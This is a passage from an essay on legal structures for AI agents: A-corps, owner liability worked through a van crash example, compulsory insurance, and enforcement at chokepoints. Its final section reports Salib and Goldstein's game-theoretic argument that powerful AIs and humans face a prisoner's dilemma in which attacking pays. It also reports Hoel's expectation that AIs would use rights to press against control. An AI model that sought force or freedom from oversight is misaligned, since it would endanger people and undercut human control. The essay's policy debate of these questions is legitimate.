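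*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) makes a similar point about treating a self-driving car as a legal person. The manufacturer could argue that the car itself should pay for a crash, but holding the car liable would be "an empty formality" if it owned nothing. The essay warns that humans would hide behind such "synthetic fronts". An A-corp could own assets, but its owner might take out the profits every month and leave it with almost nothing.

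When the A-corp's van hits the cyclist, the company pays the first $60,000. The owner is easy to identify, but Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible only for harm they could reasonably have prevented. If the owner ignored warnings about the brakes and can afford to pay, the cyclist could recover all $400,000. If the owner did nothing wrong, $340,000 stays unpaid. If the owner was careless but has only $15,000, the cyclist gets $75,000. Thin identity would improve on a memberless LLC by giving the cyclist the owner's name, but the owner may still be unable to pay.

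Compulsory insurance would do more to compensate the cyclist and encourage care. The insurer would pay for the crash, and if it charged less to cover vans with good brake sensors, even an A-corp with only $60,000 would have a reason to buy the sensors.

As Arbel and colleagues recognize, A-corps also have to be compulsory to work, because people who use AI agents would rather their agents' actions were hard to trace. To address LoPucki's worry about migration, they propose enforcing the rules where a company can't avoid contact with the authorities, such as when it wants access to American customers or computing power. Software can change its place of registration in a day, but it still needs computers and customers. Enforcement at these points would work well against businesses that rent computers from large cloud companies, but a criminal who ran a downloadable model on their own machines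 and sold only to other criminals would be much harder to reach.

The article cites the federal reporting statute to support its requirement that A-corps have identifiable owners, but the Treasury has exempted American companies from it. A legislature that wanted A-corps would therefore have to write its own disclosure rule.

### Rights as a reason to cooperate

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the A-corp's proposers, have also argued for giving some rights to AI systems themselves. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they use game theory to model relations between humans and powerful AIs, and conclude that the two sides are by default in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

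They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, which companies already have. They think a right not to be harmed would change little. But an AI that could earn money by trading with humans year after year would risk that income by attacking them, and humans would have a reason to keep trading with it.

The argument holds only if an AI gains more from trade than it could take by force, which may stop being true if AIs become powerful enough. Hoel and Aguirre object to the first step. Hoel describes rights as freedom from control and expects some AIs to use any rights they get to press for more. Salib and Goldstein could answer that powerful AIs with nothing to lose are dangerous too.

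The A-corp is a more cautious proposal, because humans would own the company and the agents would only use its property. That keeps the profits under human control, but an agent whose owner can empty the company's account at any time has less to lose, and so a weaker reason to avoid conflict, than an agent with its own money.
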